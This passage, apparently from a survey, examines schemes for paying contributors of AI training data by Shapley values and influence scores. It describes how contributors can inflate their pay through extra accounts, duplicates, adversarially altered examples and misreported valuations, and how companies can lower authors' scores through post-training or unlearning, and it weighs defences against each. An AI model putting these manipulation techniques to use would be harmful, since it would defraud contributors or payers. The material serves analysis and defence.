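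The problem can return if a group's payment is divided equally among its accounts. Suppose the company groups the two newspaper archives together and the group earns $7. With one account each, the owners get $3.50 apiece. If A opens a second account, A holds two of the three accounts and gets $4.67. A gains $1.17 from the extra account, compared with $1 under ordinary Shapley values without grouping.

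Burnat and Davidson prefer to divide a group's money according to the number of distinct documents each owner contributed. This works only if the company has a fixed rule for who gets credit when several accounts submit the same document.

A test of the method used a simulated market of eight contributors with 60 examples each, whose data trained a simple classifier. One contributor either split its data among three accounts or put copies of its data in extra accounts. The table shows how much it gained from each manipulation, averaged over 50 runs with different random numbers.

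| Payment rule | Three-way split | Duplicates under extra names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal pay per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value of each account | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Raw Banzhaf value of each account | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value of groups, matched by source records | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of groups, matched by similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of groups, with known ownership | 1.00 | 0.96 |

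Grouping removed the gain from duplicates but had no effect on the split unless the company knew who owned each account. The source records in this test identified the original of each example, so the company could use them to link a copy to its original. It couldn't use them to link the three parts of a split dataset, because those parts have no examples in common. Burnat and Davidson got the same result with news articles and photographs, where only known ownership stopped pure splits.

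Wrong links can make grouping worse than not grouping at all. In a test with slightly altered duplicates, Burnat and Davidson added links between different contributors' data at random. The gain was 1.71 without grouping. With grouping, it rose from 0.96 with no wrong links to 1.20 with a 5% error rate, 1.89 with 20% and 2.46 with 40%. Removing 40% of the correct links did much less damage, raising the gain only to 1.13.

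The company in this test gave every account in a group an equal share, so an attacker with several accounts took money from the honest contributors in the same group. In another test, with a 20% error rate, dividing the money by documents instead of by account reduced the attacker's gain from 1.80 to 1.38. A company that isn't confident about a match should therefore probably leave the data separate.

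Grouping protects the payments, but a document that someone submits ten times can still have ten times the weight in training unless the company also trains on the standard versions. Grouping may also take a lot of computation for a large text collection. If most documents are unique, there could be almost as many groups as documents, and the company would have to calculate far more values than if it calculated one per contributor.

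### Paying for documents instead of accounts

Lee and colleagues' Faithful Group Shapley Value stops contributors from gaining by splitting their data across accounts, even if the company doesn't know who owns the accounts. The method treats each document as a player and calculates its Shapley value, and each contributor is paid the sum of the values of their documents. Moving documents between accounts leaves the list of players unchanged, so it can't change the contributor's total.

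They derive this rule from five axioms. Four adapt Shapley's axioms to groups, and two of these now depend on a group's members. One gives a group nothing if none of its members ever adds anything, alone or together. The other gives two groups of the same size equal amounts if their members match one for one in their effects.

The new axiom, faithfulness, requires a group's value to stay the same however other people divide up the rest of the data.

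These axioms allow only one rule. When every document forms its own group, they reduce to Shapley's axioms, so each document must get its Shapley value. If some of the documents are then combined into one group, the remaining documents keep their values by faithfulness. Since the total is fixed, the new group must get the sum of its members' Shapley values.

In the all-or-nothing example, the owner of the English text would get $8 and the translator $4, whether the owner put the two halves of the text under one account or two. The owner has no reason to split the text because the rule already pays the higher amount for one account.

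This rule can reduce what small contributors are paid. Suppose A owned three of the four batches of medical notes and B owned one. Ordinary Shapley values for the two accounts would give A $10.50 and B $4.50. With a value for each batch, every batch earns $3.75, so A gets $11.25 and B gets $3.75. Lee and colleagues could reply that equally good batches should earn equal amounts. The rule is also useful for collecting societies. If two members with one batch each registered as a single account in the earlier example, ordinary Shapley values would give them $7.50, compared with $8 as separate accounts. With a value for each batch, they would lose nothing by joining.

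The company still has to decide what counts as a document. If contributors decided, the owner of an essay might earn more by submitting it as two files. A fixed unit, such as a passage of 500 words, would prevent this.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on the Shapley Royalty Share, the method that Wang, Deng and colleagues used for the four painters and the brand logos. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands, then split Google's logos into two accounts of 20 and 10 images, and did the same with Sprite's. Under the original method, each brand's combined share rose substantially, and each received more than Vodafone even when the prompt asked for a Vodafone logo. The shares stayed stable when the researchers instead valued each image separately and added up the values.

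In another experiment, they valued medical records from 442 people with diabetes and grouped the data in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. With ordinary group values, the young, the middle-aged and the old each ranked first among age groups under at least one grouping, so the choice of groups can change the ranking even when nobody is trying to cheat. With the faithful values, the young always ranked first.

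Lee and colleagues found a way to estimate a group's total value directly, without calculating a value for every document. The number of utilities they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents, rather than to its square. But each utility normally requires a trained model, which rules the method out for a corpus of millions of documents. In-Run Data Shapley and influence functions are faster and may offer the same protection. They score each training example separately, so if a company adds up the scores of a contributor's documents, the total doesn't depend on how many accounts the documents came from.

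None of this stops copying. If A's recipe collection counts as one document, a copy still raises A's payment from $4 to $4.67. The gain could be larger if each example is scored separately, because one extra copy in a huge training set would hardly change the model, and each copy might score nearly as much as the original. Copying can also raise payments under a top-k rule. In the earlier example, four songs had scores of 40, 10, 9 and 1, and the top three shared $6 equally. If the owner of the first song entered it twice and both copies scored 40, the owner would receive $4 instead of $2, and the song that scored 9 would get nothing.

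Lee and colleagues call it an open problem to protect against both copying and splitting for any utility function. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two methods by grouping the copies, then adding up the Shapley values of each owner's groups. This should work where every group has a clear owner, but they don't claim it works in general.

### Identity checks and records of origin

Now suppose D, who has no recipes, registers a copy of A's. Under the Shapley value, A and D get $2.33 each, so A loses $1.67 of the original $4. Under the raw Banzhaf value, they get $2 each. The raw Banzhaf value discourages A from copying A's own data, but it still rewards D for copying that data. Even a perfect similarity detector would show only that the two collections match, not which one is the copy.

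Burnat and Davidson explain that a company that sees only the data and the account names can't tell whether two identical submissions come from one owner or two. To pay A and not D, the company needs a reliable record of who created the recipes or holds the rights to them. A timestamp may not be enough, because D might register first. To stop people from splitting their data under a rule that pays by account, the company needs to know which accounts belong to the same person or company, even when their data has nothing in common. That could require licence records, links between accounts or identity checks like those banks use.

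A fee for each account would be simpler. In the translation example, a second name earns the English owner an extra $2, a third another $1 and a fourth another $0.60. If each extra account cost $1.50, the owner would stop at two accounts, and a fee of more than $2 would remove the incentive to add any. But a company that can't tell which accounts are extra has to charge everyone. A fee of more than $2 would then keep out a writer who expected to earn $1.50, though it would hardly affect a large publisher.

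A fine for false accounts affects honest people less, provided that the company can detect the false ones. *FedMark-FM* (2026), which designs a data market for adapting AI models, gives a condition under which splitting doesn't pay:

r × (k − 1) × δ ≥ ε

Here r is the proportion of extra accounts that the company detects, k is the number of accounts, δ is the fine for each extra account it catches, and ε is the most the split could earn. If a second account could earn $2 and the company detects 80% of them, a fine of $2.50 is enough. If it relies on a duplicate detector that catches only 1% of pure splits, the fine has to be $200. A false accusation could then cost a small contributor far more than they would ever earn from the scheme, so contributors would need a way to appeal.

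Detailed records also reduce privacy, as Burnat and Davidson acknowledge. People who write under a pseudonym about an illness or an abusive employer may have good reasons not to prove who they are. A collecting society could check their identity and give the AI company only a code for each person. The company could then recognise accounts with the same owner without learning the owner's name. This would be easiest in music, where collecting societies already have ownership records. Someone who wrote an old anonymous forum post may be unable to prove it, and would get nothing from a scheme that required proof.

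## Contributors who alter their data or misreport its value

Even if a company knows who owns every account, contributors can raise their scores by changing their data. If they help measure its value, they can also interfere with the measurement. Researchers have demonstrated both in small experiments, often with large gains.

### Why unusual examples score high

Gradient-based scores tend to be larger for training examples that the model fits badly. If the model already predicts an example almost perfectly, the example's gradient is small because there is little left to correct. TRAK's score reflects this through the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the example's correct label. If the model gives a 99% probability to the correct label "cat" for a photograph, the factor is 0.01. A slight change to the photograph that lowers this probability to 50% raises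 the factor to 0.5, making the score 50 times as large if nothing else changes.

The gradient also has to point in a useful direction. A cat photograph labelled "dog" has a long gradient, but training on it would probably make the model worse at recognising other cats, so its score could be negative. A contributor who wants a higher score therefore does better to keep the correct label and alter the picture.

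Unusual examples can deserve high scores. A model may learn more from its first picture of a hairless cat than from its thousandth picture of a tabby. But an ordinary picture that somebody has altered to confuse the model can score just as high.

### Small changes to pictures and text

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, measured how much a contributor could earn this way. (They are a different group from the one that devised the Shapley Royalty Share.) They assume the company retrains its model periodically and keeps most of the old data, so a contributor can study one version before submitting data for the next. The contributor never sees the company's training data, test examples, parameters or scores. The contributor starts with real examples and makes only small changes, because the company's quality checks might catch larger ones. The company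 pays by a top-k rule with k set to 100.

In the Shadow Attack, the contributor knows what kind of data the company uses and how it trains the model. They train imitation models on similar data, then alter their own examples to raise the scores those models give them. In the Outlier Attack, the contributor only needs to query the company's current model for predictions. They alter their examples until the model becomes less confident of the correct answer. The Outlier Attack is the more realistic threat to a commercial AI service because any customer can query the model.

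In both attacks, the contributor prepares the data before the company trains the model that determines the payment. For influence functions, Wang and colleagues prove that changing a small fraction of the training data moves any example's score only slightly. An altered example that scores high on the old model should therefore also score high on the new one. The proof assumes a loss that curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of neural networks, but the attacks worked on neural networks too. The table gives the manipulation gains.

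| Task and model | Scoring method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | Influence functions | 4.56 | 6.44 |
| Handwritten digits, small neural network | Data Shapley | 2.86 | 1.95 |
| Handwritten digits, image network | TRAK | 4.17 | 5.96 |
| Photographs, larger image network | TRAK | 2.17 | 1.85 |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | Not tested | 2.63 |

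The abstract says the Shadow Attack raises pay "by at least 200%", but in the experiments pay rises only *to* about 200% of its original level, a doubling. The payment shares before and after the attack also imply gains of 4.87 and 2.24 for the first and fourth rows, slightly more than the paper reports.

In three of the four image tests, the contributor supplied 100 of 11,000 training examples. With logistic regression, the Outlier Attack raised the contributor's share of the payments from 0.98% to 6.31%. Random changes of the same size barely affected pay for handwritten digits. For photographs, random changes raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, a 1.32-fold increase, so some of the Outlier Attack's 1.85-fold increase may come from making the pictures noisier.

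Keeping the scoring method and the parameters secret gave little protection. When Wang and colleagues scored the small network's data with influence functions or TRAK instead, both attacks still at least doubled the contributor's pay. A contributor with full access to the model gained 6.62 with logistic regression and 2.34 with photographs, not much more than the Outlier Attack gained without that access. In the largest test, which used 60,000 photographs, altering 100 of them gained 6.2 with the Outlier Attack and 20 with the Shadow Attack. The Shadow Attack's gain was so high partly because the contributor started with only 0.09% of the payments.

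The evidence for text is weaker. The language model was tiny and read 64 characters at a time, and the attack replaced 15 characters in each passage. A human editor or a spelling checker would probably notice these replacements more easily than the changes to the pictures.

A higher score may still be a correct estimate of influence, because the altered picture may affect more outputs than the original did. However, the company wants to pay for data that improves its model, and these experiments measured the payments but not whether the model improved.

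### Synthetic data in distributed training

In federated learning, contributors keep their data and train copies of a shared model on it. Each one sends the resulting change in the parameters, called an update, to a central server, which averages the updates and starts another round. Hospitals might use this to train a model together without sharing patients' records. The server never receives the data, so it has to evaluate each contributor by their updates.

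In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) let one of ten contributors add a small batch of synthetic images to its real data. The images belonged to categories the contributor had few or no examples of. In every round, the contributor adjusted the images so that training on them would move the model by a normal amount in roughly the direction it was already going. The server calculated a version of the Shapley value for federated learning.

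The researchers used three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), FashionMNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). They trained three types of neural network on each. The attacker was always the contributor who scored lowest when no one cheated.

| Images | Network | Attacker's share of credit | Rank after attack | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
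| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.5% → 16.8% | 2 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0% → 7.6% | 6 | +7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0% → 11.6% | 4 | −1.9 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 0% → 7.4% | 6 | −0.9 |
| FashionMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 0% → 8.9% | 7 | −4.4 |
| FashionMNIST | VGG16 | 0% → 10.7% | 5 | −3.6 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0% → 9.3% | 6 | −2.9 |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 0% → 9.5% | 7 | +2.1 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 0% → 12.6% | 6 | −2.4 |

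An equal split would give each contributor 10%, so the attack usually raised the lowest-paid contributor to about an average share. Most of the others lost credit, while a few kept theirs or gained a little. Gao and colleagues report leave-one-out results for only one combination of dataset and network, and there too the attacker rose from the bottom of the ranking.

They conclude that the attack preserves accuracy. This is roughly true on average, since accuracy fell by 0.7 points across the nine tests, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 7.1.

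When altered data makes the model more accurate, the contributor may deserve the extra pay. For example, a hospital with no records of a rare disease supplies something useful if it generates realistic ones that help the model recognise the disease. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the higher score to better coverage of missing categories. That explanation fits their finding that contributors who already ranked near the top gained little from the attack.

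But some of the credit required no new examples. In a separate test, the lowest-ranked contributor only aligned its update with the direction in which the model was already moving. It rose from tenth place to seventh and received 10.5% of the credit, compared with fourth place and 16.3% for the full attack. A company could check whether the synthetic data is worth paying for by training several times with and without it and comparing the accuracy. On FashionMNIST, accuracy fell with all three networks, so the company would have little reason to pay for it.

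The attack may also be harder to carry out than the experiments suggest. Gao and colleagues say the attacker can't see other contributors' updates, but the algorithm they describe uses the median of those updates as a guide.

### Misreporting during valuation

A contributor can also manipulate the calculation of its pay without tampering with the final model. If contributors keep their own data, they have to help train the comparison models that a Shapley calculation requires, and they can train those models on different data from what the company asked for. Zheng, Cai and colleagues call this a data overvaluation attack in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (2025).

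Suppose a clinic has patient records from two years and a laboratory has one set of test results. Each of these three blocks of data adds 6 points to the model's utility, whatever else is in the training data, so the final model scores 18. If the company calculates a Shapley value for each block and adds up the clinic's two values, the clinic's total is

(2/3) × v(all) + (1/3) × v(both years) + (1/6) × [v(year 1) + v(year 2)] − (1/3) × v(lab) − (1/6) × [v(year 1 and lab) + v(year 2 and lab)]

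With honest reports, this comes to 12 points for the clinic, and the laboratory gets the other 6. Some of the utilities are subtracted, and the clinic can influence two of them. When the company asks for a model trained on either year of records and the laboratory's data, the clinic can submit corrupted records, so the model scores 6 instead of 12. When the company asks for a model trained on either year alone, the clinic can secretly use both years and score 12 instead of 6. Each of these four lies adds 1 point to the clinic's total. The clinic then gets 16 points and the laboratory 2, although the final model hasn't changed.

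Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three contributors who owned 11 or 12 blocks between them. Over 90 runs, they picked one contributor at random to misreport. The table shows the gains from misreporting if the company pays a fixed price per point.

| Valuation rule | Apartment rents | Bank marketing | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2.39 | 2.06 | 3.10 |
| Leave-one-out | 534 | 56 | 98 |
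| Banzhaf value | 4.48 | 1.81 | 3.62 |
| Beta(4,1) | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truth-Shapley | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The leave-one-out gains are so large because the honest scores were close to zero. In the diabetes test, the attack on the Shapley value pushed the other two contributors' combined value slightly below zero. False values also led to worse choices of data. When the company kept only the two apartment blocks with the highest Shapley values, the attack lowered the model's accuracy from 89.9% to 83.5%.

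Truth-Shapley, the rule that Zheng and colleagues propose, prevents the attack by treating each contributor's complete dataset as a single player. In the example, the clinic's value becomes

(1/2) × v(both years) + (1/2) × [v(all) − v(lab)]

The clinic's total is again 12 points. The clinic can still sabotage the model trained on its own records, but that would lower its pay. It takes no part in training the model that uses only the laboratory's data. The company then uses another Shapley calculation to divide the 12 points between the clinic's two yearly blocks of records. Misreporting at this stage could only move credit from one block to the other.

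More generally, Zheng and colleagues prove that honest reporting is optimal under a rule that calculates values as a weighted sum of utilities, if the rule meets two conditions. It must give no weight to combinations that include only part of a contributor's data, and combinations that include all of it must never count against that contributor or in favour of the others as a group. The proof also assumes that contributors believe their real, complete data would produce the best model they can offer, so it does not cover someone who wants to damage the final model.

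In exchange, Truth-Shapley offers less protection against false names. Lee and colleagues defend against splitting by adding up a value for each document, the kind of calculation the clinic exploited. Truth-Shapley treats each account as one player, so a contributor can again earn more by splitting data across accounts. As with score smoothing, it is simpler for the company or an independent auditor to do the measuring, which here means holding the data and training the comparison models.

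### Paying for honest data

A standard way to reward honest forecasts in economics is to score them against events the forecaster can't foresee. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to data. The company keeps a hidden validation set and measures how much each combination of contributors' data raises the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden examples. It then divides the credit with a semivalue such as the Shapley value.

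Suppose a model trained with a hospital's records predicts a 70% chance of heart disease for each patient in a certain group, and without them it would predict 50%. If 70% is right, the records are worth 0.12 bits per hidden patient on average. Now suppose the hospital submits three copies of every record, which raises the model's prediction to an overconfident 90%. The expected value drops to −0.10 bits, because the penalty for patients who turn out to be healthy is so large. If the company measured accuracy instead, copying would not lower the records' measured value, since the model would predict heart disease for everyone in the group at either 70% or 90%.

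Sim and colleagues prove that honest submission maximises a contributor's expected payment if everyone else is honest. The proof also assumes that contributors agree on the statistical model, that the hidden examples fit it, and that each contributor has only one identity. It covers Bayesian models, which calculate how probable different parameter values are given the data. Developers of commercial generative models instead search for a single set of parameters with a low loss.

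The guarantee also requires the company to fix the price per point of score in advance. If the company instead divides a fixed pot in proportion to the scores, as many royalty schemes would, a contributor's submission also affects the price per point and the proof no longer applies. A cap on payments weakens the incentive too. In one capped test, a contributor who submitted three copies of its data earned the same maximum as an honest one.

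This method requires a secret validation set, because a contributor who knew its contents could discard any data that didn't help with it. Secrecy alone does not protect other scoring methods. In the Shadow and Outlier attacks, contributors raised their pay without seeing the exact test examples.

A company with no suitable validation set can test each contributor's data on examples from the other contributors. This approach is related to peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports fit other people's. Sim and colleagues don't let contributors supply the examples for their own test, because a contributor could choose examples that the rest of its data predicts well. A dishonest contributor can still hurt the others. In their tests, one contributor's mislabelled synthetic data reduced the other two contributors' rewards because it was among the examples used to judge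 them.

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, compare the data directly. They turn each text or picture into a list of numbers and pick a random example from the other contributors. At each position in the list, they calculate the proportion of values below the example's in two groups, one that includes the contributor's data and one that contains only other people's. The contributor's penalty is the average squared difference between the two proportions. If the proportions were 52% and 50% at every position, the penalty would be 0.02², or 0.0004. Contributors have a reason to supply more honest data because it lowers their expected penalty.

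In one experiment, a contributor with 500 genuine questions added 500 imitations written by a small language model, and the average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. When 1,000 generated flower images were added to 1,000 real photographs, the average penalty rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Three standard statistical tests also penalised these fakes, but in a simpler simulation with yes-or-no data, each test rewarded at least one way of fabricating data.

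The guarantee for text and pictures is weaker than it sounds. Clinton and colleagues prove that lying can't reduce the expected penalty by more than a small margin, but an honest contributor's expected penalty is already no larger than that margin. They also assume that everyone's data comes from the same source, so a lone Delta blues catalogue among catalogues of string quartets would look dishonest, although it might be what the model lacks. The method is therefore better suited to buying more data of a known type than to rewarding distinctive work.

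An auction can also encourage honesty about costs. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which data owners state a price, and the company ranks them by that price divided by the product of a quality score and an estimated contribution. An owner's payment depends on the price at which it would lose its place, so it has no reason to exaggerate its costs. But the proof requires both scores to be "verifiable and non-manipulable". An owner that quadrupled its estimated contribution by altering its data could ask for four times the price and keep the same rank. The paper suggests influence functions as one way to estimate contributions, and the Outlier Attack raised pay more than sixfold under that method.

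### Defences against attackers who adapt

A contributor who expects a defence can change the attack to get around it, so a defence that stops a fixed attack may not last. Some defences have failed even against attackers who did not adapt. Wang and colleagues added randomly cropped and distorted copies of the pictures to the training data, which can make a model less sensitive to small changes, but the gains still ranged from 2.1 to 8.2. When they paid only for test examples that the model had classified correctly, the gains ranged from 2.1 to 8.4.

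Gao and colleagues came closest to an adaptive test. They tested a defence that excludes updates far from the rest against an attacker that designs its updates to stay within the normal range. The defence caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, whereas excluding one of the ten contributors at random would have caught it in 10%.

The methods with proofs protect against every strategy, including adaptive ones, if their assumptions hold. The experiments are weaker evidence. Truth-Shapley gives no weight to the comparison models that the overvaluation attack manipulates, so the attacker in that test had nothing to gain and reported honestly. Sim and colleagues tested five fixed ways of cheating, such as submitting half the data or adding noise, and honesty earned the highest reward when the method's assumptions held. When they added enough noise to the hidden examples, some of the dishonest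 strategies earned more. Clinton and colleagues used simple generators that didn't try to minimise the penalty.

Real contributors would also get feedback that the attackers in the picture and text experiments lacked. A monthly royalty statement would show a photographer which altered pictures had earned the most, and the photographer could make more like them. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) studies an AI company that tries to lower the scores, and that company, like the attackers in the experiments, gets no feedback.

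A company could try dividing each gradient by its length, as Chang and colleagues do. The Shadow and Outlier experiments didn't include such a score, and an attacker might change the gradient's direction instead. A simpler precaution for published work, such as a song, is to train on the version already on streaming services, or to compare the contributor's file with that version and reject unexplained differences. This wouldn't work for data that people produce specifically for the scheme, because there is no earlier copy.

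## AI companies that lower the scores they pay on

The AI company can also manipulate the scores, since it trains the model and often chooses the validation set. It benefits from lowering the scores of paid data because it keeps whatever it doesn't pay out, whereas a contributor who cheats often takes money from other contributors.

The saving is clearest when some of the training data is free to the company, such as public-domain books or texts it already owns. Suppose a top-k rule pays one cent for each of the 100 highest-scoring examples. The company saves one cent each time a free example replaces a paid one in the top 100.

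### Learning a book well can lower its author's pay

Keating and colleagues tested a way to use ordinary post-training to move free data into those places. The Outlier Attack worked because gradient-based scores favour examples that the model fits badly, and a company can exploit the same bias. The company fine-tunes the model on the paid books, which should make their gradients smaller, and applies unlearning to the free books, which should make their gradients larger.

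Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 60% in both a paid novel and a free one. The factor 1 − p in TRAK's score is then 0.4 for each. If post-training raises the probability to 90% for the paid novel and lowers it to 20% for the free one, the factors become 0.1 and 0.8. If nothing else changes, the free novel's score is now eight times the paid novel's, although the model predicts the paid novel better than before.

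The experiment used NanoGPT, a language model with about 11 million parameters that generates text one character at a time. Keating and colleagues trained it on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of copyright-free texts, and treated 15 of them as paid and five as free. They repeated the test with five different divisions. Each model continued 200 extracts, ten from each book, and the attributor scored five positions in every continuation, or 1,000 positions in all. At each position, the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples earned equal shares. The simulated company had no information about the scoring method and never saw a score.

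| Post-training | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra | Next-token accuracy on the authors' books | Judge's accuracy in naming the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | .681 | .674 |
| Fine-tuning only | $0.65 | $0.67 | .605 | .824 |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | .580 | .792 |
| Fine-tuning and stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | .484 | .821 |

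Fine-tuning alone cut the authors' pay by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. With the stronger unlearning added, the reported cuts were 62.5% and 16.7%. The largest cut for any one author was 88.6% under TRAK, from 13 cents to about one cent.

Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which book each continuation most resembled. It was right more often after every version of the attack, so the model being judged had kept the authors' style. Keating and colleagues conclude that a company can get relatively more value from the authors' work while paying less for it.

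The accuracy figures make that conclusion doubtful. On passages held out from training, the model's accuracy in predicting the next character of the authors' books fell from .681 to .484 in the strongest case. Keating and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the model overfit, learning the particular passages too closely. Overfitting could also explain the judge's results, since a model that keeps repeating names and phrases from *Moby-Dick* is easy to recognise but may not write well. A company would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy to save on royalties. Under LoGra, the stronger unlearning saved only about one cent more than the weak version, and its accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower.

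The milder versions are a more realistic threat. Fine-tuning on good books is normal practice, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company did it to improve the model or to cut its payments. Unlearning public-domain books would be harder to explain, because companies normally use unlearning to remove private, dangerous or infringing material. A real company would also see its royalty bills and could adjust its post-training to reduce them.

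Commercial language models are thousands of times larger than the one in this experiment. Keating and colleagues report no error bars. They also didn't retrain the model without individual books, so it isn't clear how far the scores moved from the true contributions. They say they are not arguing that every attribution-based payment scheme fails.

### Would normalising the gradients help?

If large gradients are the problem, the attributor could divide each gradient by its length, as Chang and colleagues do. Choe and colleagues found that examples with very large gradients often ranked highest, and they divided each score by a measure of the example's influence on itself.

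There is a good case for lowering the scores of text with large gradients even when nobody is cheating. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) found that the error of influence functions grew in proportion to the length of the gradient. Some of the text with the largest gradients had almost no effect when the researchers removed it and retrained the model. However, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) warn in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that gradient length does matter for influence, although existing methods often give it too much weight.

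A more targeted correction removes the factor 1 − p. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* replaces the usual loss, −log p, with −log [p / (1 − p)], whose gradient points in the same direction but doesn't vanish as the model becomes confident. The researchers tested this by removing the documents with the highest scores and retraining the model. At the largest number of removals, the model's factual accuracy fell by 8% with ordinary TRAK scores and 40% with the corrected ones, so the correction made TRAK much better at finding influential documents. The correction would also cancel the change from 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.8 in the example of the two novels.

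None of these studies tested the corrections against a company trying to lower its payments. Post-training changes the direction of gradients as well as their length, so normalising would probably weaken the attack without stopping it. Normalising would also do little against a company that knows the scoring method and designs its model around it.

### Searching for a model with the desired scores

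Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, show how such a company might manipulate influence scores. They start from an honestly trained model and search for a nearby model that is almost as accurate but gives a chosen training example a higher score. The search also lowers the score of every example that currently scores higher than the chosen one.

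The 2024 version of *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* describes tests on three image datasets. A fixed network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on those numbers. They then tried to move each of 50 randomly chosen examples to first place in the ranking.

| Images | Accuracy of honest model | Success with at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Highest success | Accuracy lost at highest success |
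|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Giving the chosen example more weight in training was never enough to rank it first. That fits Keating and colleagues' finding that extra training on a book can lower its score.

The paper's scenario is a model trainer who colludes with a data seller, but a company could use the same search to make its own free data score higher than the data it pays for. When Yadav and colleagues tried to promote a group of examples, their success rate fell as the number of top places to fill grew. They also prove that some examples can't reach the top under any logistic regression model. They leave large models to future work, so the experiments don't show whether the search would be practical for a language model with billions of parameters.

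Yadav and colleagues explain why, with their type of model, it is risky for a company to train honestly and report false scores, even though this might seem easier than manipulating the model. Correctly calculated influence scores follow a formula, so a table of them for many test examples has a regular mathematical structure, which invented numbers usually break. An auditor who can submit test examples could detect this without seeing the training data. Scores from a manipulated model pass the check because they are correct for that model.

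### Ways to pay less without changing the model

A company may be able to lower a supplier's score just by choosing the validation set. In the earlier example, Publisher A supplied mathematics textbooks and earned $7.40 of every $10 when 80% of the test was mathematics. Suppose the company owned the medical handbooks that earned the rest. It could switch to an even mix of mathematics and medicine, which would cut A's payment to $5 and let the company keep another $2.40 without changing the model. Such choices can also affect who gets paid at all. In tests by Diehl and Wilson, between 2% and 5% of training examples could move into or out of the lowest-ranked tenth when the utility function changed.

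The company can also look for free substitutes. If it trained only on A's newspaper archive and C's court transcripts, it would pay A $7 and C $5. If it then acquired B's near-identical archive and counted it as another contribution, the model would still score 12, but the Shapley values would become $3.33 for each newspaper archive and $5.33 for the transcripts. The company would credit B's share to itself and pay out $8.67 instead of $12. Treating the matching archives as one group wouldn't help A much, because the company would still collect half of the group's $7.

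Companies normally look for cheaper suppliers, and A can hardly object if the second archive is a real alternative. But if the company made the substitute by having a language model rewrite A's articles, A would earn less because of a copy of its own work. A contract could prevent this by crediting rewritten text to its source, if the company had to disclose how it made its synthetic data.

A platform can also gain by withholding information about its scores. Creators who can't check the scores have to guess how well the scores track their work. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, creators work too hard if they think the scores are more informative than they are, and the platform profits from the extra effort. If creators think the scores are less informative than they are, they leave, and the platform loses their work. Secrecy therefore doesn't always benefit the platform, but the platform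 has a reason to let creators believe that the measurement is better than it is.

### Fixed pools and minimum payments

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) gives a simple example of how a payer can cheat. A company that pays a fixed price per point of score can halve its payments by halving every score. If the company instead divides a fixed share of its revenue in proportion to the scores, halving them all saves it nothing.

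However, the pool has to exclude the company's own data. Keating and colleagues also divided a fixed dollar, but part of it could go to the free books. If the 15 authors had shared the whole dollar, the company would have saved nothing by lowering their scores. It could still have moved money from one author to another, which might be worthwhile if it had a commercial interest in one of them.

A fixed pool also has drawbacks. The company pays the same amount even if outside data turns out to contribute very little, and it could still try to shrink the revenue that counts towards the pool, for example by bundling its AI service with other products. The size of the pool has to be negotiated, and a large AI company has the advantage in bargaining. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) analyse a dominant buyer that licenses work from individual creators. The buyer pays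 too little to encourage the level of effort that would be best for society, and the shortfall is greatest for the most original creators because the buyer prefers representative data.

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators together and divides the money according to their contributions to social value. In their model, this solves both problems. They assume that everyone has full information and that the intermediary serves the creators faithfully, so they describe the proposal as a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

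Minimum payments limit how much a company can save by lowering scores, but they don't prevent underpayment that stays above the minimum. Suppose the authors in the NanoGPT experiment were guaranteed at least 40 cents of each dollar. The strongest attack under TRAK would then save the company 32 cents instead of 46. The version with weak unlearning would still save 25 cents, because it leaves the authors with 47, which is more than the guarantee.

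A contract with a fixed fee and a royalty reduces the incentive more evenly. If the fee makes up 80% of an author's expected income, cutting the royalty by 62.5% lowers that income by only 12.5%. But the larger the fee, the less the payment depends on measured contribution. Authors who expect the company to lower their scores would have good reason to ask for more in advance.

### Audits and measures fixed before training

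The attributor in Keating and colleagues' experiment is already independent, but writers still lose money because it correctly calculates the scores of a model that the company has altered. Repeating the calculation would not reveal this, so an audit would also have to cover the post-training.

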